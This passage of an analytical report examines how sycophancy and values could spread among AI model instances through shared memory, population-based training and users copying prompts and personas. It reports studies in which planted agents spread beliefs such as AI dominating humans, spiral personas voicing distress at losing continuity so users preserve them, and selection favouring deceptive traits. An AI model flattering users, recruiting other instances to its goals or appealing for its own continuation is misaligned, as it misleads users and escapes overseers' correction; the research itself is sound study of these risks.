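If formatting habits can spread through a shared memory, values might too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that this is a serious possibility for future agents. At present, an instance can influence others only indirectly, for example when people copy a persona from one chat to another. But exchanging lessons only in conversation would be inefficient for agents that learn on the job, so the post predicts that they will share a memory bank or even weight updates. Coding agents that work on the same task and read one file of standing instructions already share memory on a small scale. With a larger shared memory, every other instance could end up reading what one instance concluded about its own goals.

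On this argument, some values would also spread better than others. An instance with a goal of long-term influence has a reason to leave notes that give later instances the same goal, while an instance without such a goal has no particular reason to pass its values on.

The risk is greatest if many instances share their updates, people can't read those updates, and nothing limits how far an agent can drift from the checkpoint its developer tested. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unlimited and unreadable updates to the public, though open-source versions are likely eventually. Plain-text memories are easier to inspect than unreadable updates, but also easier to copy.

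No one has yet shown values learned from user approval spreading in this way. The nearest evidence comes from *Mind Viruses*, in which Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted ideas. In one experiment, six agents worked on a coding project, and one had instructions to spread a belief through messages. The team had refined these instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief.

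Devotion to whale welfare spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they set up a project to preserve whale sounds. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted a belief that had to reach them through an intermediary, and a short warning in their instructions protected agents almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

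Those beliefs came with an explicit drive to recruit others. An instance that has only learned to flatter its user would lack such a drive, but its behavior might spread without one. The Slack agent had no instruction to spread its action items to other users, but it added an action item anyway because the earlier praise was still in the history it read.

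## Replacing low-rated instances with copies of high-rated ones

A shared memory can spread one lesson while leaving the instances different in other ways, but overwriting one instance with a copy of another replaces everything it had learned with everything the other has learned. *Population-based training* (PBT) trains many models at once and repeatedly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

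### How the algorithm works

In one common version, each round has four steps:

1. Each model trains separately for a while, with its own hyperparameters.
2. The system scores every model.
3. Each model in the bottom 20% discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a model picked at random from the top 20%.
4. The system multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, at random, and training resumes.

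The score used to choose which models to copy can differ from what the models train on. Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models on example sentences but chose which models to copy by a standard measure of translation quality that models usually can't be trained on directly. A developer could likewise let instances learn from thumbs-up ratings and copy the ones whose users return most often.

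The method works well when the population is large enough. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the best of 80 models scored 9,001 points with PBT and 6,506 without it. With only 10 models, the scores were 5,509 and 5,635, so copying brought no gain. Populations of 10 or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results, while 20 or more gave consistent gains. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the problems of small populations to greediness, meaning that the method keeps whatever scores best now, so a small population can lose the variety it needs to escape a mediocre solution.

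If the models are instances of one assistant and the score is user approval, approval affects them twice, once when each instance learns from its user and again when the developer decides which instances to copy. Ranking instances by user satisfaction could also favour those that agree with their users. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this mistake in reward models.

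One round of replacement can raise the average level of flattery and reduce its spread. Suppose that flattery follows a bell curve across a large population, with its average at the release checkpoint's level and a standard deviation of 1, and that more flattering instances always get higher ratings. The top quarter of instances average 1.27 and the bottom quarter −1.27. If exact copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter, flattery in that quarter of the population rises by 2.54 on average, so the overall average rises by 0.64. The variance falls from 1 to 0.60.

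The average squared distance from the release checkpoint is still 1, because the copies are as far above the checkpoint as the instances they replaced were below it. Without any instance learning anything, copying has converted 40% of the spread among instances into a shift in their average.

Real ratings also depend on the user and on luck. If the correlation between flattery and ratings is $r$, average flattery rises by $0.64r$ and its variance falls by $0.40r^2$. At $r = 0.5$, one round raises the average by 0.32 and removes only 10% of the variance.

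### How quickly founding lines disappear

A *founding line* is one of the original instances together with all its descendants. Suppose there are 16 instances, and in each round the developer replaces the 4 lowest-rated with a copy of each of the 4 highest-rated. The table compares two extreme cases. In one, ratings depend entirely on inherited traits, which never change. In the other, ratings are pure luck.

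| Rounds | Lines left if ratings are inherited | Average lines left if ratings are luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.5 |

In the first case, copies of the best instance also rank at the top, so its line grows from 1 member to 2, 4, 8, 12 and finally 16. But even when ratings are meaningless, more than half the lines die out within five rounds, because a line can't return once it is gone. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of two of their populations and found that all the final models in each descended from a single initial model, although several large families had survived for a long time.

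If one instance in 16 has an odd way of handling emergencies, averaging all 16 keeps about a sixteenth of that quirk. Copying can spread it to every instance at full strength, even if no user ever rated it, because the instance that had it was copied for its high ratings on other things.

Losing founding lines doesn't always reduce variety in behaviour, because copies of one popular instance can grow apart again as they learn from different users. In *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021) contrast an example population of close relatives that has five kinds of behaviour with one of distant relatives that has only two. When they evolved simple programs and other solutions under five selection rules, the correlation between behavioural and ancestral variety was inconsistent and sometimes negative.

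Instances with similar weights can also behave differently, so a developer who checks only the weights can miss variety in a population. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared PBT with other methods on tasks that kept changing, and measured how often two members of a population chose different actions in the same situation. The PBT populations usually lost most of their variety during the first task, and in four of the settings two members differed in only 1% to 12% of situations. In DeepSea, a game with a single rewarded path, they differed in about 42% of situations, more than under any other method tested, although their weights were still similar.

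### Gains now, losses later

Early scores can be a poor guide to which models will do best in the end. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Lowering it usually improves a model's score at once, so population based training (PBT) lowers it too soon and the model learns less afterwards. On a large set of photographs, image classifiers reached 71.7% accuracy with PBT's schedule and 76.6% with a hand-tuned one.

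Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) connect this problem to how often copying happens. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, they used population-based training (PBT) on 32 controllers for simulated robots, replacing the bottom quarter with altered copies of the top quarter every million steps. They compared this with random search, which trains the same number of models without copying. On a two-legged walking task, PBT led by 3,822 points to 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps, PBT had barely improved, to 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. PBT finished behind random search on four of the five tasks.

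Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. In *hyperparameter collapse*, models with low learning rates repeatedly score best in early comparisons, until the whole population can make only small adjustments. In *diversity collapse*, repeated copying gathers the population around one solution and removes models that might have found a better one. To isolate the second cause, they gave every model the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only weights. This helped on some tasks, but on others the population still fell behind models that had trained alone. Less frequent copying generally improved long-term results.

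Flattery might raise approval at first but limit it later, as an early cut in the learning rate does with accuracy. An instance that corrects its user could get worse ratings in the first week but earn more trust over a year. If the developer replaced low-rated instances every week, that instance might be deleted before anyone could tell whether it would.

### An unpriced trait in a simulated market

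In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested selection on language-model agents that got no feedback and had no memory. Each population had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which began as rewordings of one short instruction to answer arithmetic questions.

In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit.

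An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, Claude rewrote "with variation" the prompt of a survivor chosen at random from the five most profitable. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rules, so they couldn't plan around them.

In a third, neutral condition, there was no money. The experiment removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten versions of randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

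| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Agents removed per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lines left | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest line | 47% | 93% | 32% |

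The token market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Its surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the accuracy market told agents to work step by step. Models make fewer mistakes when they write out their working, but this uses more tokens, so favouring short answers also lowers accuracy.

Accuracy and token use are *correlated traits*, which tend to change together because they share a cause. Their correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and still 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from the markets. In the earlier bell-curve example, if ratings depended only on flattery, a trait with a correlation of 0.82 to flattery would rise 82% as many standard deviations as flattery in one round, even if the developer wasn't measuring it.

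Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy from optimising for approval is another case of correlated traits. That fits only part of the evidence. When users reward agreement directly, sycophancy is itself a rewarded trait. It would be a correlated trait if, for example, users rewarded only warmth and warmer instances also happened to correct fewer mistakes.

In the neutral condition, which had rewriting but no selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude's rewriting tends to produce prompts that encourage more working. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition, so selection shouldn't be credited with the whole rise. The accuracy market's higher token use may not have come from selection at all, since it wasn't significantly higher than in the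 neutral condition. In the token market, selection was strong enough to reverse the apparent drift towards more working.

The neutral condition also helps to explain the loss of founding lines, because it replaced as many agents per round as the token market but kept about five times as many lines. The main difference was which agents survived and left copies. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

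Turnover stayed high in the token market partly because its agents were still unprofitable. In the last round, an average answer cost 160 units and earned 100. In the accuracy market, an agent that was right 94% of the time gained an average of 70 units per round.

The experiment used one model, one kind of task and two payment rules, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often. Arithmetic answers are easy to check, and a real customer would probably stop using a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The risk is greater where users can't easily check what they get, as with an assistant's opinion of their business plan.

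### When harmful traits score well

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) examines a related problem using an abstract simulation with no language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for its effect on a test score and one for its true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value, even though no intention to deceive is involved.

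Instances with higher scores are copied more often. The chance that a new instance is a copy of instance $i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta F_i}$, where $F_i$ is the score of instance $i$ and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar rule to describe population-based training (PBT). The correlation $\rho$ between a belief's effect on the score and the belief's true value measures the quality of the test.

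In the simplest version, test quality ($\rho$) affected the final share of deceptive beliefs far more than selection strength ($\beta$) did. The share fell from about 35% to zero as $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1, but stayed between 19% and 21% across the whole range of $\beta$. Weaker selection mostly made the population take longer to settle.

Another version drew beliefs from benign, deceptive and neutral clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs had equally good scores on average, while neutral ones scored lower, so the test favoured the first two groups but didn't separate benign beliefs from deceptive ones. When the deceptive cluster made up 10% of the initial pool, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population. The share probably rose, but it's wrong to say that it tripled, because the first figure counts only members of the deceptive cluster, while the second counts every harmful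 belief that raises the score, including some from the neutral cluster.

Eicher also found that improving the test's ability to detect harm reduced the final deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself and slightly lowered the population's true value. Combining both changes with random mutations produced the largest reduction, 8.7 points.

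If user approval is the test, $\rho$ is how closely approval tracks what is good for users. Eicher's results suggest that copying popular instances more gently would delay the spread of harmful traits more than prevent it. But this depends on the simulation's assumptions that beliefs are separate units whose effects add up, that all evaluators judge alike, and that true value affects which models leave copies only through the test. Real users may notice harm and leave, or give a thumbs-down after acting on bad advice. That would weaken selection for harmful traits, at least when users can see the harm.

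### Similar practices in real development

An A/B test gives different users different versions of a product and measures which version does better. If the developer then releases the better version to everyone, it has completed one round of scoring and replacement. Meta's comparison of three chatbots trained on hearts included the scoring step, as did OpenAI's live trial of the flattering GPT-4o update. Developers also retire variants, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy personality, although low approval isn't always the reason.

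The closest match is probably how people set up agents. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their market to imitate people who try different system prompts, abandon the ones that do badly and copy the ones that do well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who imitate more successful peers' choice of assistant, but occasional random changes keep them from settling on a single configuration.

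In other ways these practices differ from PBT. An A/B test usually compares a few versions that people designed rather than dozens of randomly altered copies. Developers can also reject a popular version if it fails a safety test. They often know why they made a change, so they can look for side effects that a blind search would miss.

People also decide what to copy, which makes the process more like breeding animals than like evolution in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss the worry that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Copying by approval favours such drives only if they help an instance please its users, but it favours flattery much more directly.

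PBT fits personal assistants worst. It scores all its models by the same measure, but the photographer and the accountant rate their instances by different standards, so a higher rating may only mean that the user is easier to please. The instances' memory stores also contain private facts that would be useless or harmful in someone else's assistant. A developer could copy an instance's general instructions or added weights and leave each user's facts in place. The accountant's instance would then keep its stored tax deadlines but take on the manner that the photographer's instance had learned.

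## How people pass on prompts and personas

If the photographer posts their assistant's standing instructions on a forum, the accountant can paste them into their own assistant to copy its manner, without a developer's help. People also share memory files, settings for coding agents and whole personas, which are characters for a model to play. They share these things as text, so a copy lacks anything the original learned in its weights, and another model may respond to the same text differently.

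Researchers in cultural evolution study how information changes as people pass it on. Their models apply to prompts as well as to songs or recipes, because people copy some prompts more than others and often change the ones they copy.

### Whom people copy

In *success-biased copying*, people copy whoever seems to be doing best. Less successful prompts and personas disappear, so variety falls, and it falls faster if everyone agrees on what counts as success. If photographers and accountants each copy the most satisfied people in their own trade, the two trades may settle on different prompts.

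In *conformist copying*, people adopt the most common variant more often than its share would predict. Suppose 60% of users have prompt A and 40% have prompt B, and in each round every user looks at three random users and takes the majority's prompt. A's share rises to about 65% after one round, 72% after two and 97% after five. B eventually disappears, even if it is the better prompt. On another forum where B started with 60%, A would disappear. Conformity can therefore preserve differences between groups while removing them within each group.

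*Random drift* is change caused only by chance in who copies whom. If each user copies one random user per round, A's expected share stays at 60%, but its actual share changes randomly until one of the prompts is lost. With $N$ users, the chance that two random users have different prompts is multiplied by $1 - 1/N$ per round, on average. At that rate, it halves in about 14 rounds in a forum of 20 people and in almost 700,000 rounds among a million users.

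Who can see whose prompts also matters. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had ten agents write stories and then rewrite them for ten rounds using their neighbours' stories. The stories became more alike in every network, fastest when every agent saw all the others, more slowly in two loosely linked cliques and slowest in a ring. These are preliminary results from five runs per network, but they fit earlier findings about people. One large public library of prompts would probably reduce variety faster than many small groups that rarely exchange anything.

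### Copying and learning in one equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of unequal copying from the effect of changes within each carrier of a trait. Let $z_i$ be the trait in instance $i$, such as how many false claims out of 100 it accepts. Let $w_i$ be the number of instances in the next period that descend from it, including the instance itself if its user keeps it. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the average difference between those descendants and instance $i$. Then the average trait changes by

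$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The first term is positive if instances with more of the trait leave more descendants. If all instances are isolated, each has one descendant, itself. The covariance is then zero, the second term is the plain average of the $\Delta z_i$, and all the change comes from learning.

Both terms matter in the following example. The first user admires the third user's assistant and replaces their own setup with a copy of it. The second instance, the third instance and its copy then keep learning from users who like agreement.

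| Instance | False claims accepted | Descendants | Claims accepted by descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 0 | – |
| Second | 18 | 1 | 21 |
| Third | 30 | 2 | 32 and 34 |

The average rises from 20 to 29. The average of $w_i z_i$ is $(0 + 18 + 60)/3 = 26$, and subtracting $\bar{w}\bar{z} = 20$ gives a covariance of 6. The descendants of each surviving instance accept 3 more claims on average than that instance did, so the second term is $(0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3$. Copying therefore accounts for 6 of the 9 points and learning for 3. Copying also cuts the variance from 56 to 32, and learning raises it slightly to 33. If the descendants had instead become 3 points less sycophantic, the average would still have risen by 3.

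The equation holds whatever the causes are, so a positive covariance doesn't prove that anyone copied the third instance for its flattery. People might have copied it because it also writes excellent spreadsheets. The second term covers every change between an original and its copies, including a user's edits and differences in how a new model behaves.

### Convergence without selection

These changes can all go in the same direction. If everyone who retells a story drops its odd details, stories that began differently will end up alike, even if people pass on all of them equally often. Retelling pulls the stories toward a common form, called an attractor, and this pull is called attraction.

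In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for attraction in language models. They gave a model a human-written text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800. Software scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

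For each model, instruction and property, the team fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}}.$$

If each chain starts from the previous chain's output and $s$ is between −1 and 1, applying this formula repeatedly gives values that approach $I/(1-s)$, the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. For example, with $I = 600$ characters and $s = 0.25$, the position is 800 characters and the strength is 0.75. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,100 over 50 steps, while one of 400 would grow to 700. The earlier learning rule, in which each instance closes a fixed share of the gap to its user's target, has the same form.

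Looser instructions produced stronger attraction. It was strongest with "continue", followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and most texts soon had toxicity scores close to zero. Attraction was weaker with Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. The direction could also depend on the model. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. The main patterns held when the team used 100 starting texts and when it reworded the instructions.

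"Strength" here measures how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, not how similar the final texts are to each other. If the final texts were random, $s$ would be near 0 and the measured strength near 1, even though the texts would vary widely. A straight line also allows only one resting point, but the positivity of texts from both Llama models settled into two clusters. The evidence of convergence is much better for toxicity, because the scores themselves bunched together.

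People who share prompts often ask a model to tidy or adapt them, and each rewrite can change the prompt a little, as in a game of telephone. If thousands of shared prompts grow more alike and more flattering, user approval isn't necessarily the cause, because repeated rewriting could have the same effect. Claude's rewriting may have caused a similar drift in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition. A fair test would pass the same prompts along chains of model rewrites with no users or ratings, and measure how much of the change still occurs.

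Even then, approval might have helped to create the attractor before release. Perez, Kovač and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen attraction for toxicity and weaken it for reading difficulty. They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attractors where people's preferences are strong and uniform, and weakens them where preferences differ. Two models are weak evidence, but if this explanation is right, a taste shared by earlier raters could make prompts converge long after the rating stopped.

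### When 512 users imitate each other

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* combines success-biased copying with random change. Each of its 512 simulated users has a setup with two parts, a choice among three models and an instruction to act either selfishly or for the group. Their assistants play games that set a player's own reward against the group's, such as harvesting from a shared resource. After each generation of games, user $i$ meets a random user $j$ and copies their setup with probability

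$$p_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the reward that a user's assistant earned, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it stands in for the user's satisfaction. The strength of selection, $\beta$, is 1, which is quite weak. Users copy an equally satisfied peer half the time, and since the gap in rewards can't exceed 1, the chance of copying always stays between 27% and 73%. Each part of a setup also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random, which adds up to two or three changes per generation across the whole population.

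The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Group reward is 0% at the lowest possible total and 100% at the highest.

| Game and group size | Users with a group-minded setup | Most common setup | Group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) | 65% |
| Public goods, 64 | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) | 4% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) | 57% |
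| Collective risk, 64 | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) | 23% |
| Shared resource, 4 | 56% | Gemini, group-minded (43%) | 91% |
| Shared resource, 64 | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) | 15% |

In groups of 64, copying satisfied peers left almost everyone with a selfish setup and a poor result. In groups of four, several cooperators sometimes end up together by chance, and they can do so well that others copy them.

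The population settles around a typical mix but never becomes uniform, because random changes keep bringing back lost setups and the gentle rule removes them only slowly. Some of the variety in the table also comes from averaging different runs. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, Gemini's selfish setup had an average share of 41% with a standard error of 2 points, which implies that its share varied by roughly 20 points between runs.

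Two users with the same model and instruction can have assistants that behave differently. Users can see a peer's model, instruction and satisfaction, but not the exact strategy the peer's assistant uses. A user who copies a peer therefore gets a new strategy, drawn at random from 512 that the model wrote for that instruction. Someone who copies a popular persona may likewise get an assistant rather different from the original.

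The collapse in large groups probably wouldn't happen with flattery. A selfish assistant earns its reward partly by making other users worse off, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads, whereas a flattering assistant can please its user without making other people's assistants less pleasing. Imitation could therefore make flattery common without the fall in satisfaction that would alert people to a problem.

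### Spiral personas

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes AI personas that people seem to have spread. Lopez read hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and found many people posting on behalf of personas that claimed to have awakened. She calls them *spiral personas* because they wrote about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025. They became much more common at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o, several weeks before the update that made the model more flattering, which many people blamed.

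The users shared *seeds*, which are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's assistant. They also made *spores*, collections of text that define one persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them worked. Lopez later reports in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026) that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as a website or a campaign for AI rights. About half of the tracked accounts stopped posting this kind of material after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025. But OpenAI brought the model back within days, so the decline doesn't clearly show whether the phenomenon depended on it.

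These are one person's observations of people who chose to post in public. They can't show how common spiral personas are, and there is no comparison group of heavy users without one. Lopez thinks most of the personas harm their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but this judgement is also based on posts.

It is also unclear how much of the similarity comes from copying. According to CivAI, the behaviour usually seemed to arise without a seed. Some users were upset to find elsewhere what they had taken for private insights, which also suggests that GPT-4o had an attractor that led separate conversations to the same themes. Anthropic found something similar when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other. But people in these communities could read one another's posts, so copying may have strengthened a pattern that the attractor started. Lopez believes that almost any model can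 produce a spiral persona if a user tries to get one, but that GPT-4o was nearly the only model to produce them unprompted. If so, seeds would matter most for spreading the personas to other models.

*Persona Parasitology* argues that what gets copied is a pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona can be kind and even sincere while the pattern that produces it spreads in ways that harm people. It also predicts that how a pattern spreads will affect how much harm it does. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship does better if its user stays well enough to keep coming back, while one that spreads through public posts can do more damage and still find new users. On this view, distinct strains should appear by late 2026, and if the patterns remain uniform, that would be evidence against strong selection.

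A commenter on Lopez's post objected that comparing personas to parasites leaves out why people help them. Someone who believes a persona is conscious and in distress may spread its messages out of kindness. The objection seems right if the goal is prediction, because a model of copying has to include whatever makes people copy.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, and that it usually favours selfishness towards other species. Competition between companies and between militaries could therefore produce AI agents that deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wants this result.

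Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, and breeders have made many of them gentle by not letting aggressive animals reproduce. The result depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to develop and release. They add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, because people also breed dogs to attack.

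In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Boudry accepts the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three say that experiments have already shown AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions. They also argue that breeding can go wrong because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and no practical amount of observation can rule out rare catastrophic failures. This is their best point against relying on domestication, and it applies even more to ordinary users, who see only their own conversations.

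Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out how accurate human choices have to be. In their model, an aligned instance spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more instances. People reward an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. The reward is worth a fraction $B$ of what an instance normally earns. Selection favours full alignment if

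$$(2s-1)B \ge c.$$

If helping uses 10% of an instance's resources and people reward the helpful kind of instance 90% of the time, the reward must be worth at least 12.5% of normal earnings. At 60% accuracy, it must be worth at least 50%. At 50% accuracy, no reward is large enough, because both kinds gain equally and only the helpful kind spends resources on helping. Helpful systems need an advantage over their competitors, so it isn't enough that AI systems depend on people or that helping makes people better able to support AI in general.

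People might also support AI only by restoring instances after a failure that hits a whole family of models at once. Alignment then works like insurance. Suppose such a failure has a 2% chance of happening in each training cycle, alignment carries the same 10% disadvantage, and instances can't recover without people. Selection then favours aligned behaviour 20% of the time if people choose perfectly, about 8% of the time if they choose with 90% accuracy, and never at about 85.5% accuracy. Lo and Zhao also show that people may stop choosing carefully, since each person has to do their own checking while everyone shares the benefit.

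User approval counts as a reward in this model, but its accuracy depends on the trait being judged. Lo and Zhao assume that people choose at least as well as chance. When users prefer flattery to a correction they need, they choose worse than chance, and the formula gives the helpful behaviour no advantage, however large the reward. The same users might choose quite accurately between an assistant that books the right train and one that doesn't.

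Selection by user approval therefore counts as domestication, but it is a borderline case, because few people who copy prompts and personas are trying to breed anything. Darwin described a process between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection. People keep the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. Someone who copies a likeable persona does much the same. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe the mindless copying of ideas as relatively blind, and note that it can spread superstitions and fads that work against people's interests.

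This kind of selection can favour behaviour that looks like self-preservation if users find it moving. Many spiral personas wrote of an "ache" at losing continuity when a chat ended, and some of their users responded by saving them as spores and carrying them to other models.

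## How users change and switch in response

People who saved a spiral persona and carried it to another model were reacting to what their assistant had become. Most of the models described so far leave out such reactions. In them, each user has a fixed taste and one assistant, although in one model authors drifted towards their assistants' writing style. Real users may come to want something different or leave for a rival product. Researchers have studied these reactions most closely in recommender systems, which pick the films, songs or products each person is shown.

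### Learning from clicks the system caused

A recommender shows each user some items, records their clicks or ratings, and retrains on those records before recommending again. Users mostly react to what they are shown, so the records reflect the system's earlier recommendations as well as the users' tastes.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example with two users, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to recommend a drama to both first. Both rate it highly, so the system recommends more dramas, which they also rate highly. Eventually it treats the two users as having the same taste, even though every rating was honest. It would have found the difference if it had recommended a science-fiction film to both.

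Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose preferences never changed. At each step, new items arrived and every user chose one, based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high the system had ranked it. The team compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an "ideal" one that had access to how much each user would actually enjoy every item.

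Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how alike two users were. The index is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. If two people have chosen 10 items each and have 4 in common, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should have some overlap, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

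When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, all four made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing without any matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment also tended to be the most homogenised. This is only a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that a system that describes everybody with a few common patterns will send people with unusual tastes towards items that suit somebody else.

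### A dispute over one line of code

Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the recommender currently rated as most similar. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true preferences instead. Changing this one line of code out of hundreds reversed some of the results. Two of the recommenders now homogenised users less than the ideal one did.

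Suppose a system mistakes a horror fan for a science-fiction fan and shows them the same films as an actual science-fiction fan. Matching users by the system's estimates of their taste pairs these two and shows too much overlap. Matching users by their true taste pairs the horror fan with another horror fan, who has seen different films, and shows too little. Winecoff and colleagues consider both measures reasonable, yet the same mistake counts as homogenisation on the first and as its opposite on the second.

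Their objection applies to only part of the result. Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random, a comparison that doesn't depend on which users the system classes as similar. All four recommenders still made these users more alike than the ideal one did, and the recommender that promoted popular items had the largest effect.

Krauth and colleagues tested whether the feedback loop itself makes users more alike. They compared a recommender that learned from its own recommendations with an otherwise identical one that learned from ratings of randomly chosen items. The loop made users more alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but less alike in a rebuilt version of Chaney's simulation. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the recommender's design and the amount of data can matter more than the loop. The two teams' results are compatible because a recommender can, for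 reasons unrelated to feedback, make users more alike than an ideal one would.

Researchers who measure the spread between assistants will face a similar choice about how to group users. If they group users by the assistants' memories of them, the groups will reflect the assistants' mistakes. It would be safer to fix the groups before the assistants start learning.

### More variety for each user, less for everyone

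Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the real purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories. They simulated two more years of shopping, with recommenders retrained every month. Across runs, the share of purchases that came from recommendations ranged from none to all.

The team measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over categories and close to 1 when nearly all are in one. As customers relied more on recommendations, the average individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, which means individual customers spread their purchases more evenly. But with most recommenders, the purchases of the whole population became more concentrated.

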